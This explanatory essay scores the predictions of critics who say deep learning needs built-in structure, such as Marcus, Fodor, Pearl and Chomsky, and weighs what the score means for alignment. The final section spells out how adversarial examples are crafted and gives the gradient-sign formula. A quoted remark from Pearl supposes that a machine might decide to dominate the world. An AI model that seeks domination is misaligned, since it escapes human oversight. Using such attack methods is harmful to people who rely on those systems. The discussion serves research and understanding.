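# Scoring the Predictions of Deep Learning's Structure-First Critics, and What the Score Means for Alignment

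## Who are the critics who say AI needs built-in structure, and what is their argument?

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's prominent AI systems. Engineers show many examples to a large network of simple computing units, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its outputs fit. They build in very little knowledge of language, physics or people beforehand. Since the 1980s, a loose group of philosophers, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists has argued that this cannot be enough, because reliable intelligence needs structure that general-purpose learning does not supply, such as symbols, rules, innate concepts and explicit models of how the world works. They can fairly be called "structure-first critics", though they agree on little else.

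An older dispute about minds underlies the engineering one. Nativists think a mind starts with substantial innate knowledge or machinery, while empiricists think it learns nearly everything from experience. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) attributes the empiricist view to Alan Turing, who in 1950 imagined a child's mind as a notebook with "rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets". The question now also matters for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable values. Some of the critics doubt that anyone can do this with a system that lacks the structure to hold values.

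### Learning from data, and what structure would add

A neural network consists of units in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel or a code for each word. Hidden layers transform the data, and an output layer produces the answer. "Deep" refers only to the number of hidden layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. Each unit adds up the weighted signals it receives and passes on a result. The standard training procedure, backpropagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

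A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives a reward, such as a game score, rather than correct answers to copy. Training strengthens whatever behavior brought more reward. Developers of language models now use both methods. Either one counts as unstructured learning when the network is general-purpose and starts with little knowledge of its domain. Even such a network can have some built-in structure. For example, the wiring of convolutional networks, which process images, builds in the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture.

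The sentence "John loves Mary" illustrates most of what the critics would add. A variable is a placeholder that any suitable item can fill, like the x in an equation. Here, John fills the variable "the one who loves". A rule is an operation that applies to whatever fills the variable, familiar or not, which is how English speakers can put an invented verb into the past tense. A representation is compositional when its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. In an example from *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, the content of "Mary loves John" depends on that of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor". Innate concepts are those a mind has before it learns anything from experience, and they may include "person" or "object". A causal model represents what causes what, so a system that has one can work out what John would do if Mary moved away.

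### The systematicity argument

The classic version of the argument dates from an earlier wave of interest in neural networks, then called connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this link between the two abilities systematicity.

Someone who learned English by memorizing a huge phrase book could know the entry for "John loves Mary" and have no idea how to say "Mary loves John", because each entry has to be learned separately. People learn vocabulary in roughly that way, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer", but they don't learn sentences that way.

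Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the difference by giving sentences parts. Suppose a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. A speaker who knows this rule, and knows that "John" and "Mary" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, can form "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John", "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". If sentences had no parts, the connection between these four would be a mystery. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the same is true of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, so the mental states behind the two thoughts must share their parts too. On their account, connectionist models do not operate on representations with parts of this kind, so they concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network.

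They meant "parts" strictly enough to reject one possible repair, in which a modeler represents the thought that John loves Mary by switching on one unit for John-as-lover, one for loving and one for Mary-as-beloved. In that scheme, John-as-lover is no more closely related to John-as-beloved than to "has a handle". Someone could have the first unit without the second, and the model doesn't explain why nobody does. They were also ready to bet that most animals are systematic, since it would be strange for an animal to be able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square.

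The argument concerns explanation more than performance. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that engineers can wire a network to produce almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, including one that handles both sentences. They objected that connectionism also permits a mind that handles only one, so it cannot explain why real minds have no such gaps. They accepted networks that implement a symbol-processing machine.

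Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, describes the upshot as a dilemma in which networks either fail as accounts of thought or succeed by implementing the symbols they were supposed to replace. Connectionists had answers from early on. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, noted many attempts to put structured representations into networks and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Others doubted that human thought is as regular as the argument requires. Millière also cites research on the internals of trained networks, which do seem to learn a way of attaching fillers to roles, such as "John" to "lover", although role and filler are only partly independent. Later networks with no built-in compositional rules have also done well on tests of recombining familiar parts.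 A critic can still reply that such networks must be implementing symbols after all, but if every success is counted that way, no result could be evidence against the theory.

### From sentences to rules, and from rules to models of the world

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made the argument easier to test. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he splits the idea that the mind manipulates symbols into separate hypotheses, any of which could be false while the others are true. The opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, lists them: the mind represents relations between variables, it has recursively structured representations (phrases inside phrases), and it distinguishes individuals from kinds (Felix from cats in general).

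Marcus's best-known experiment, from 1997, dealt with variables. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks then copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111), they would output 14 (1110). Changing the settings or adding hidden units or layers did not help. "Copy the number" and "copy the first digits, then write 0" fit the training data equally well, and the output unit for the last digit had only learned to stay off. People who see a few such examples nearly always guess the first rule. A network trained only on sentences in which Mary is loved would have a similar problem with a sentence in which Mary loves someone.

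Infants, like adults, seem to extend rules to new items. In a study that Marcus describes in the book's third chapter, *Relations between Variables*, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to patterns such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then looked longer when they heard "wo fe fe" than when they heard "wo fe wo", although every syllable was new to them. Marcus accepted that some networks can represent rules, and he was explicit that he was not ruling out every form of connectionism. A network that gives each variable a single unit will copy any number, because a connection with a weight of 1 passes the value along unchanged. When a variable is spread over several units, only some networks represent the rule.

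Lake and colleagues applied the argument to whole tasks. They contrast pattern recognition, which finds features that predict an answer, with building models that explain observations and can be reused for other purposes. One of their examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. A reinforcement learning network from the AI company DeepMind trained on about 924 hours of play, almost 500 times as much as the professional gamer it was compared with, and reached less than 10 percent of human performance. Improved versions reached 83 and 96 percent, but still needed hundreds of hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within about 20 minutes. A person can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible or beating a friend by only a little, while the network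 would need retraining.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the humans, unlike the network, came to the game with years of experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. People have "start-up software" from early in life. By two months or so, infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another, and they soon expect agents to have goals. People then learn new things by extending these causal models and reusing their parts. On this view, understanding that John loves Mary involves a model of John as a person who wants things, which lets a listener guess what he will do when she walks in. But Lake and colleagues did not claim that any of this has to be innate. They would accept a network that learned the same models from experience, which makes them the mildest of the structure-first critics.

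### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, gathered the complaints into a list. Deep learning, he wrote:

1. needs huge amounts of data, where people can learn from a definition or a handful of trials;
2. learns shallowly, so that little carries over to situations that differ even slightly from training;
3. has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause;
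4. struggles with inferences that a text leaves open, or that turn on the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary";
5. is not transparent enough, with millions of parameters that carry no human-readable labels;
6. is poorly integrated with prior knowledge, even knowledge as settled as Newton's laws;
7. cannot inherently tell causation from correlation;
8. presumes a largely stable world, like the board game Go and unlike politics;
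9. works well as an approximation but is easy to fool, so that its answers often do not deserve full trust;
10. is difficult to engineer with, since good performance in one setting guarantees little in another.

Marcus saw several of these problems (the need for large amounts of data, poor transfer, difficulty with open-ended inference and how easily networks are fooled) as extensions of the earlier one with odd numbers, in which networks do well close to their training examples and break down further out. He worded his claims more carefully than his reputation suggests, and nine of his ten headings contain the phrase "thus far". Later accounts did not always keep this caution. Tsimenidis (2020), discussing Marcus's ideas in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that when networks have to extrapolate, "their failure is absolute".

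### Where the other critics stand

The linguist Noam Chomsky is the strongest nativist of the group. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) argues that children have an innate grammar that limits which languages they can learn, while programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. Marcus's worry was nearly the opposite, that networks generalized too little. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped create the modern mathematics of cause and effect, cares more about causal models than grammar. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and frequent coauthor of Marcus, works on common sense, such as how people know without training that a polyester shirt can't be used to make a salad.

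François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, emphasizes novelty. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, runs a test that places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to infer the goal (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). He has also accused OpenAI of setting back progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) connects that remark to the industry's overindulgence in language models. Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, argues that language models cannot reliably make or check plans on their own and should work alongside external programs that check the plans.

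Few of these critics want to abandon neural networks. Marcus compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, useful alongside hammers and pliers, and he conceded that purely symbolic systems had often been brittle. He proposed combining the two, with learning for perception and symbols for inference. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or logical checkers are called neurosymbolic, though people now dispute which successful systems qualify. Lake and colleagues also wanted to combine the strengths of both approaches. In Pearl's scheme, a causal model supplies the formula for an answer, and deep learning can be used to estimate the formula's value from data. Chomsky's essay is the exception, because it proposes no fix.

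### From architecture to alignment

An architectural argument about alignment infers how hard a system is to align from how its makers built it, without waiting to see how it behaves. The structure-first version is a chain:

1. A system without built-in structure does not really understand anything; it matches patterns.
2. A system without understanding behaves unreliably once circumstances depart from its training.
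3. If a system is unreliable, and opaque as well, its developers can neither install values in it nor verify that the values are there.

Suppose developers train a system to refuse when John asks for help deceiving Mary. If the system has learned something about those words but nothing general about deception, it may well help when Mary wants to deceive John. Developers can't spot this problem by looking inside the system, because they will find only weights.

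Different critics make different parts of this argument. Chomsky and colleagues argue almost directly from a lack of understanding to a lack of ethics. They quote ChatGPT's noncommittal answers about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, and conclude that it shows "moral indifference born of unintelligence". Their other evidence is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls turned racist in 2016. One conversation and one failed product are weak evidence for a conclusion about a whole class of machines. Tsimenidis objects to opacity instead, and would keep black-box systems out of forensic work and terrorism detection. Marcus did not go as far in 2018. He thought it was unclear how much opacity would matter in the long run, and accepted that it might not matter if systems became robust enough.

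Any of these steps could fail on its own. A network without classical symbols might still behave dependably, a model that makes arithmetic mistakes might still be consistent in what it refuses to do, and researchers might learn to interpret the weights. Adding structure wouldn't guarantee safety either. Pearl expects future machines to have counterfactual logic and, with it, regret and responsibility. But in an interview with his coauthor Dana Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he said such a machine "might decide it wants to dominate the world on its own".

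### Impossibility, persistence and remedy

The critics' predictions commit them to quite different things. An impossibility claim holds that unstructured learning cannot achieve something however far developers scale it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, provides the most rigorous example. He sorts questions into three levels:

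- Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y given that we see x: what does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if we make x happen: what if I take aspirin?
- Counterfactuals, P(y_x | x′, y′), give the probability that y would have occurred under x, when in fact x′ and y′ occurred: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one. For example, a shopkeeper cannot tell from past sales what would happen if she doubled her prices, because customers would react to the change. Pearl wrote that answers about interventions "cannot be inferred from passive observations alone, regardless of how big the data". Whether this limits a language model depends on what its training text contains. In 2023 Pearl told Mackenzie that he had not accounted for text, which can contain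 causal knowledge that people have already worked out. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own.

A persistence claim is the more modest claim that a fault in today's systems will remain in the next ones. Chomsky and colleagues made one, without setting a date, when they wrote that programmers "have struggled — and will continue to struggle" to keep chatbots both inventive and morally acceptable.

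In a remedy claim, a critic names built-in structure as the cure for the fault. Pearl makes one in his abstract directly after describing the limits of statistical learning, where he writes that to reach human-level intelligence, learning machines "need the guidance of a model of reality". Critics often present a fault and a remedy together like this, but they can be right about the fault and wrong about the cure. For example, Marcus's networks did fail on odd numbers, and an explicit copying rule would have fixed that, but so would including some odd numbers in the training data.

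## How can their predictions be scored fairly?

People who have followed the structure-first critics for years still disagree about whether events proved the critics right. Marcus's 2025 *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* complained that pundits such as the economist Tyler Cowen call him "always wrong". He reported that all 25 of his predictions for that year still seemed to be on track. Both sides can find support, partly because words like "reliably" are open to interpretation. A fair score needs the same rules for hits and misses, and for every critic.

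### Rules for a verdict

A prediction counts only if the critic published it on a known date and the original words survive. Paraphrases tend to get stronger over time, as Tsimenidis's version of Marcus's concerns did. Titles can also mislead. Many people treat Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" as a forecast that AI would stop improving. Marcus (2026) replied on X that they "misremember (or never read)" it. He said he had argued that scaling pure language models (training ever larger ones on ever more data) would not lead to AGI, and that developers would need to add symbolic tools. He described the essay in much the same way in an interview with Communications of the ACM. Scorers should judge his prediction by the body of the essay rather than by its title or the summary he wrote four years later.

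When a prediction is ambiguous, a scorer should interpret it as a careful reader would have when it was made. This excludes both the harshest interpretation an opponent could construct and the narrowest one the critic could adopt after seeing the results.

A prediction held if events turned out as that reader would have expected. It partly held if one substantial part came true and another did not, or if a fault survived in a much milder form than the reader expected. It failed if events clearly went the other way. It is undecided if its deadline lies in the future, if nobody has run the relevant test, or if its wording is too vague for any result to settle it. Claims about a fault and claims about its proposed remedy get separate verdicts.

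### Seven predictions for GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Marcus, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published seven "dark predictions" about the company's next language model. He did not expect a flop. He guaranteed that minds would be blown, and thought GPT-4 would completely eclipse ChatGPT. But he gathered from rumors that it had essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, and he reasoned that, if so, it would also be unable to build internal models of how the world works. The list is therefore a test of inferring a system's behavior from its design. In condensed form, he predicted:

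| | Prediction | Words that decide the verdict | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 will be hard to control and will make foolish errors that nobody can fully anticipate | "still", "significant number" | Persistence |
| 2 | Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will be unreliable, and so will its medical advice | "still", "longer and more complex scenarios" | Persistence |
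| 3 | It will make things up fluently, and its guardrails will be too weak or too strong | "still", "common, and easily induced" | Persistence |
| 4 | Programmers will be unable to connect its output directly to databases or virtual assistants with predictable results | "still", "reliably" | Persistence |
| 5 | It will not be a general intelligence, and will not beat Meta's program Cicero at the negotiation game Diplomacy, drive a car or guide a versatile robot | "by itself", "without external aids", "reliably" | Persistence |
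| 6 | Alignment will remain unsolved, and the model will not keep to shared human values | "still", "reliably" | Persistence |
| 7 | Trustworthy AI will come from systems with more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning, and the field will shift toward them | "only to a point", "within a decade" | Remedy |

Five of the seven predictions use the word "still". A prediction that a flaw will still occur is, by itself, very easy to satisfy. Suppose GPT-3 invented a fact in thirty answers out of a hundred and GPT-4 did so in ten. The prediction that GPT-4 would still invent facts would be correct, even though a reader who took it to mean no improvement would be badly wrong. But Marcus was usually more specific. He predicted that hallucinations, the fluent inventions of a language model, would be common and easy to induce, so their frequency matters. A rate of ten answers in a hundred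 would count as common on any ordinary reading, while one in a hundred thousand would not.

Four of the predictions use some form of the word "reliable", but Marcus never attached a number to it. How reliable a system must be depends on its purpose. An assistant that correctly interprets 98 percent of requests would be good enough for choosing music. But if a task takes twenty such steps and one error ruins it, the assistant will finish only about two tasks in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Marcus often named a purpose, such as giving medical advice or feeding a database, so a scorer can ask whether people with that purpose would depend on the system without checking every result. By this standard, a single blunder is not enough to confirm the prediction. The system's popularity doesn't refute it either, since Marcus expected GPT-4 to be a fine tool for brainstorming and first drafts.

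The phrase "by itself" matters because developers later gave language models access to search engines, calculators and programs for running code. A careful reader in December 2022 would have pictured something like ChatGPT at the time, which took in text and produced text. A model that wins at Diplomacy with a separate planning program therefore does not refute the fifth prediction. The phrase also makes parts of the prediction nearly empty, since few readers can have expected a text generator without external aids to drive a car.

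Marcus's first six predictions were about GPT-4 specifically, so a success by some model three years later cannot refute them. They soon became testable, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The seventh prediction covers a much longer period. Marcus gave the field a decade, "maybe much less", to change its focus, and imagined historians looking back from 2043.

In 2025 Marcus published the list again in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. He explained that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5", trimmed a few lines and written a new opening and ending. "I was right on the money then," he added. That could have been true of the first six predictions, but nobody could yet know whether it was true of the seventh. His small edits also affect the scoring. He cut the sentences about medical advice and the one about bad actors copying the model, and he added agents, meaning programs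 that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to the products that would struggle. He also cut the remark about GPT-4 sharing GPT-3's architecture, so the new list no longer depended on a stated condition. Because he kept "within a decade", the deadline moved from 2032 to 2035.

A fair scorer grades the claims about GPT-5 as new predictions about a new system and holds the claim about the field to its original date. Marcus is strict about dates himself. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he objected that Musk had forecast AI smarter than any human for 2025, then made much the same forecast for 2027 without mentioning the change. Marcus did tell his readers that he was reusing an old text.

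### What a hit rate leaves out

Counting hits ignores how confident the forecaster was. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then average the squared differences over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

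Suppose a critic makes ten forecasts, gives each a probability of 95 percent, and gets nine right. Each hit adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, or 0.0225 for all nine. The miss adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which is almost 98 percent of the total of 0.925. Dividing by ten gives a score of 0.0925. If a second critic has the same nine hits and one miss but said 90 percent each time, each hit adds 0.01 and the miss adds 0.81, for a score of 0.09. The second critic does slightly better, although both were right 90 percent of the time.

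Marcus's seven predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Translating his "I suspect" and "I guarantee" into percentages would be guesswork. His later bet with Miles Brundage has clearer terms, with ten listed tasks and a deadline at the end of 2027. But even a Brier score gives every forecast the same weight. If nine of ten forecasts were that the next model would make some silly mistakes, and the tenth was that no neural network would ever prove a new theorem, most readers would care far more about the tenth. That is a reason to judge each prediction separately and argue openly about which ones matter most.

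### Why persistence claims are easy to get right

A claim that a fault will persist can be confirmed by a very small share of a model's answers. A model that gives a foolish answer once in 10,000 requests and receives a hundred million requests a day will produce 10,000 foolish answers daily, and users will post the funniest ones. Developers also seldom remove a fault completely in a single new version, so predicting that the next version will still have it is a safe guess about most software. If such guesses come true 95 percent of the time, someone who always says 95 percent will have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, which is very good but requires no insight into neural networks.

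A critic can also change the examples while keeping the same claim. Scott Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* described such an exchange in 2022. Alexander had predicted that developers would soon fix the many flaws of the image generator DALL-E, and pointed out that they had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier language models. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. He may have been right, but a critic who replaces each fixed example with a new one should also specify which result would show that the problem is gone. Otherwise the claim can never fail and should be counted as undecided.

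Riskier forecasts come true much less often. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them publicly a year later. Each prediction has to name a deadline and either an event or a threshold. By the report's own grading, the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits. Many of the misses came true later. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This was graded a miss in 2019, but chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022. A larger collection, HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026), covers forecasts on all sorts of topics from the technology forum Hacker News,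 and 41 percent of its 5,807 graded forecasts came true outright.

The State of AI team notes that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". A critic who is right 90 percent of the time when predicting that things will stay the same may therefore be no better at forecasting than the team, which scores 57 percent. That 57 percent may also be generous, because the team grades itself and half credits for partial hits add nine points. The team advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

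A persistence claim also deserves more credit if experts were saying the fault was about to disappear, because the critic took a real risk in contradicting them. Marcus wrote his list against what he called tremendous optimism about GPT-4, and some prominent people made extravagant forecasts in those years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and four had missed, including forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

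### Scoring 2,218 claims with language models

The most ambitious attempt to score one critic is Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026). Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and had language models judge them on the evidence available on March 2, 2026. In the main pipeline, Anthropic's Claude gave each claim a verdict using its own judgment. In a second pipeline, meant as a more conservative cross-check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documentation from AI companies.

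Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was more often right than wrong where evidence could settle the matter, and did best on specific technical faults. The results varied a lot by topic. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, Goldblatt reported that Claude marked 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucination as supported, and 41 percent of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. Goldblatt also said that the evidence went against the "hitting a wall" claims, and that Marcus made them more often as the contradictions accumulated.

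The 57 percent for hallucination is hardly comparable to the State of AI team's 57 percent, because the team was forecasting events up to a year ahead, while many of Marcus's claims are not forecasts. One commenter quoted two entries from the dataset, both with the time-horizon field left empty. In one, Marcus describes the current limits of driver-assistance systems, and in the other he suggests that Tesla's product names mislead customers and may cause deaths.

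The commenter asked why Claude had marked the Tesla claim as supported, but the dataset doesn't include a reason. Goldblatt mentioned official investigations that bear on the claim, but admitted that the entry amounts to "Claude said so". No human had checked the verdicts, and when Goldblatt invited readers to report mistakes, one replied that this was asking them to do the work that Goldblatt had skipped. Language models were also judging claims about language models, which could bias the results in either direction, and Goldblatt had no fully satisfactory answer to this problem. The cross-check doesn't remove it, because companies have little reason to document their products' worst failures.

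Equal weighting may be the most serious weakness. Another reader found that the supported claims included the remark that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. That remark counts as much toward the total as a claim that the whole approach to AI will fail. One commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true small claim would lose value when Marcus used it to support a false large one. This would fit the structure-first critics well, who usually mention a mistake to argue for something bigger.

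Goldblatt defended the dataset as closer to a structured first draft than a final assessment, and argued that the distribution of verdicts is informative even if any single verdict is arguable. That holds if the errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out over many claims. But if the model consistently rated one kind of claim too leniently, the total would be distorted however many claims it judged.

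### How far models agree as judges

The choice of model noticeably affects the verdict. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), researchers from the fact-checking company Lenz, Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia gave five leading models 1,000 claims that Lenz's users had submitted. The models could search the web and had to choose between True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False. All five returned usable verdicts on 997 claims. They were not unanimous on 63 percent of these. On 23 percent, two models' verdicts were at least two steps apart, as True and Mixed are. On 34 claims, one model answered True and another False.

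Agreement among the five models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Swapping one model for another would still change the results. Perplexity's model rated 32 percent of the claims True, while Google's rated 60 percent True. Much of that gap comes from how the models use the scale. If True and Mostly True are counted together, the five models range only from 60 to 73 percent. A scorer who reports a single percentage of "supported" claims has also chosen which ratings to count, even if the report doesn't show that choice.

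The models were unanimous on about half of the claims with a clear True or False verdict, but on only about one in ten of those in between. Many of the critics' predictions are likely to fall in between, so the models agreed least on the kind of claim where someone scoring Marcus would most need help. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide, because they rated their certainty at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76 percent of their answers, including many on which they contradicted one another.

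The Lenz study had no human answer key, so it measures disagreement rather than error, and human judges would also disagree about some of these claims. The practical lesson is that a verdict is of little use without its reasons. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* uses a slower method to assess another AI skeptic, arguing through the claims in prose. Luu's judgments may also be biased, but readers can see where they disagree with the reasoning.

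### Whose predictions get remembered

Even careful verdicts will mislead if the predictions being judged are an unrepresentative sample. People remember famous misses. Marcus wrote in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that his "hitting a wall" essay had been ridiculed by more people, and by a larger number of famous people, than anything else he had published, though he thought it had stood the test of time. Whether or not he is right, people will remember an essay that Sam Altman and Elon Musk have mocked sooner than a numbered list of predictions from Christmas Day. Some collections deliberately select failures. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) contains only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it is a useful history of overconfidence but can't show how accurate anyone is.

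Some critics also get more attention than others. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus reasonably complained that Newton, a technology journalist, had criticized AI skepticism by focusing almost exclusively on him. Marcus publishes far more than the other critics, so he has had more chances to be wrong. Cautious claims, such as Lake's view that machines need causal models but could perhaps learn them, rarely become famous.

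Critics who change their minds, as Pearl partly did in 2023, also tend to be overlooked. A list of people who still call themselves critics in 2026 would leave out anyone the results had fully persuaded. Leaving out their failed predictions would make the group look more accurate than it was, while leaving out their changes of mind would make it look less willing to revise its views. The fair approach is to keep the old prediction's score and to score the new position from the day the critic adopted it.

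Claims about the present need a different check because they can already be out of date when published. In early 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of American states with their population, area and median income, and it left out several states. He also gave it tasks such as counting the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces, and took its mistakes as evidence that hopes for AGI were a "madness of crowds". *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong forum post, objected that he had used the free version, which ran a model from May 2024. OpenAI's newer model o1, available for $20 a month, listed all 50 states and made none of the mistakes he had found. The post agreed with Marcus that AI agents were not yet working well.

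The scope of the claim determines which system a scorer should test. If a critic names a product, the scorer should test that product, but if the claim is about language models in general, the scorer should test the best one available to the public at the time. Marcus's report that free ChatGPT had left out states was accurate, but it was already out of date as evidence about what language models could do.

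## Did learned systems become robust?

A robust system keeps working when conditions differ from those its makers prepared it for. Half of Marcus's ten concerns from 2018 are about robustness, and so are three of his seven predictions for GPT-4. The 2018 concerns were largely accurate about the systems of the time. They are also persistence claims, because Marcus treated the faults as a reason to look for different tools, and a careful reader would therefore have expected them to last.

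### When new data differ from the training data

Training makes a network's average error small on examples from one source. It doesn't constrain what the network does with other inputs, which is why Marcus's early networks could get every odd number wrong. Researchers call a difference between the training data and later data "distribution shift".

Marcus took one of his best examples from an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on 16 networks that answered questions about short passages. One network had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who won Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl", and put similar decoys into other passages. The networks' average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent. A network that looks for a name near words resembling the question will do well on ordinary passages, which rarely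 contain decoys, and badly on these. An Atari-playing network likewise failed at the game Breakout when researchers moved the paddle to a different height.

Marcus illustrated his complaint about data with the word "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition can say at once whether they have any schmisters. Deep learning, Marcus wrote, "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". Language models acquired such a mechanism within a few years. A user can now put the definition in a prompt, and the model will apply it without any change to its weights.

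Learned systems still need a lot of data, but they now use most of it in the first stage of training. According to Marcus, GPT-1 learned from 4.6 gigabytes of text, GPT-2 from 46 and GPT-3 from 750. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 900 years to read GPT-3's training text, assuming six bytes per word.

After that training, models can adapt quickly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize test of unfamiliar environments. The model also used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. A system that had learned only "specific contingencies for particular scenarios", as Marcus said of the Atari network, could not have achieved this.

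A critic can reply that modern training data are so broad that very little lies outside them. That may well be true. If it is, the limit Marcus found in 1997 still exists but no longer helps much in predicting which tasks a model will fail. And if we may count the "start-up software" that people bring to a video game, as Lake and colleagues argued, it seems only fair to count a network's earlier training too.

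More training also fixed some failures that seemed to come from a network's design. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K, not as single letters. But DeepSeek-R1, which its developers made by training the same base network to reason step by step, spells the word out and correctly counts one D.

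Marcus's worry about an unstable world is harder to settle. He contrasted the fixed rules of Go with politics and economics, which keep changing, and mentioned Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu from web searches until it missed the peak of the 2013 season. A language model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so its knowledge goes out of date. In a review of GPT-4 that Communications of the ACM republished, Marcus pointed out that the model seemed to know little about 2023. He added that hallucination was still "rampant" when Microsoft's Bing combined the model with current search results. Language models now routinely search the web, which makes up for much of their outdated knowledge. Searching doesn't stop them from making things up, which is why *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a training method for models that search. It also doesn't show that a network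 can forecast an economy whose workings have changed.

### Inputs that someone designed to fool the system

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Attackers can find one with backpropagation, the same calculation that trains the network. They apply it to the pixels instead of the weights, to see how the error would change if each pixel changed slightly, and then move every pixel a tiny step in the harmful direction:

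altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image)

Here ε is the size of the step. The attack works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit takes in 150,000 pixel values through weights of size 0.01. If the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction, the unit's total moves by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.04, so a network can cope well with ordinary noise and still be easy to attack.

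Some attacks also work on physical objects. Marcus listed lightly defaced stop signs that networks mistook for speed limit signs, and 3D-printed turtles that they mistook for rifles. He noted that researchers had known of the weakness since 2013 and had found no robust solution. These examples show that the image classifiers of the time were not robust. Language models, which far more people now rely on for answers, have related weaknesses.

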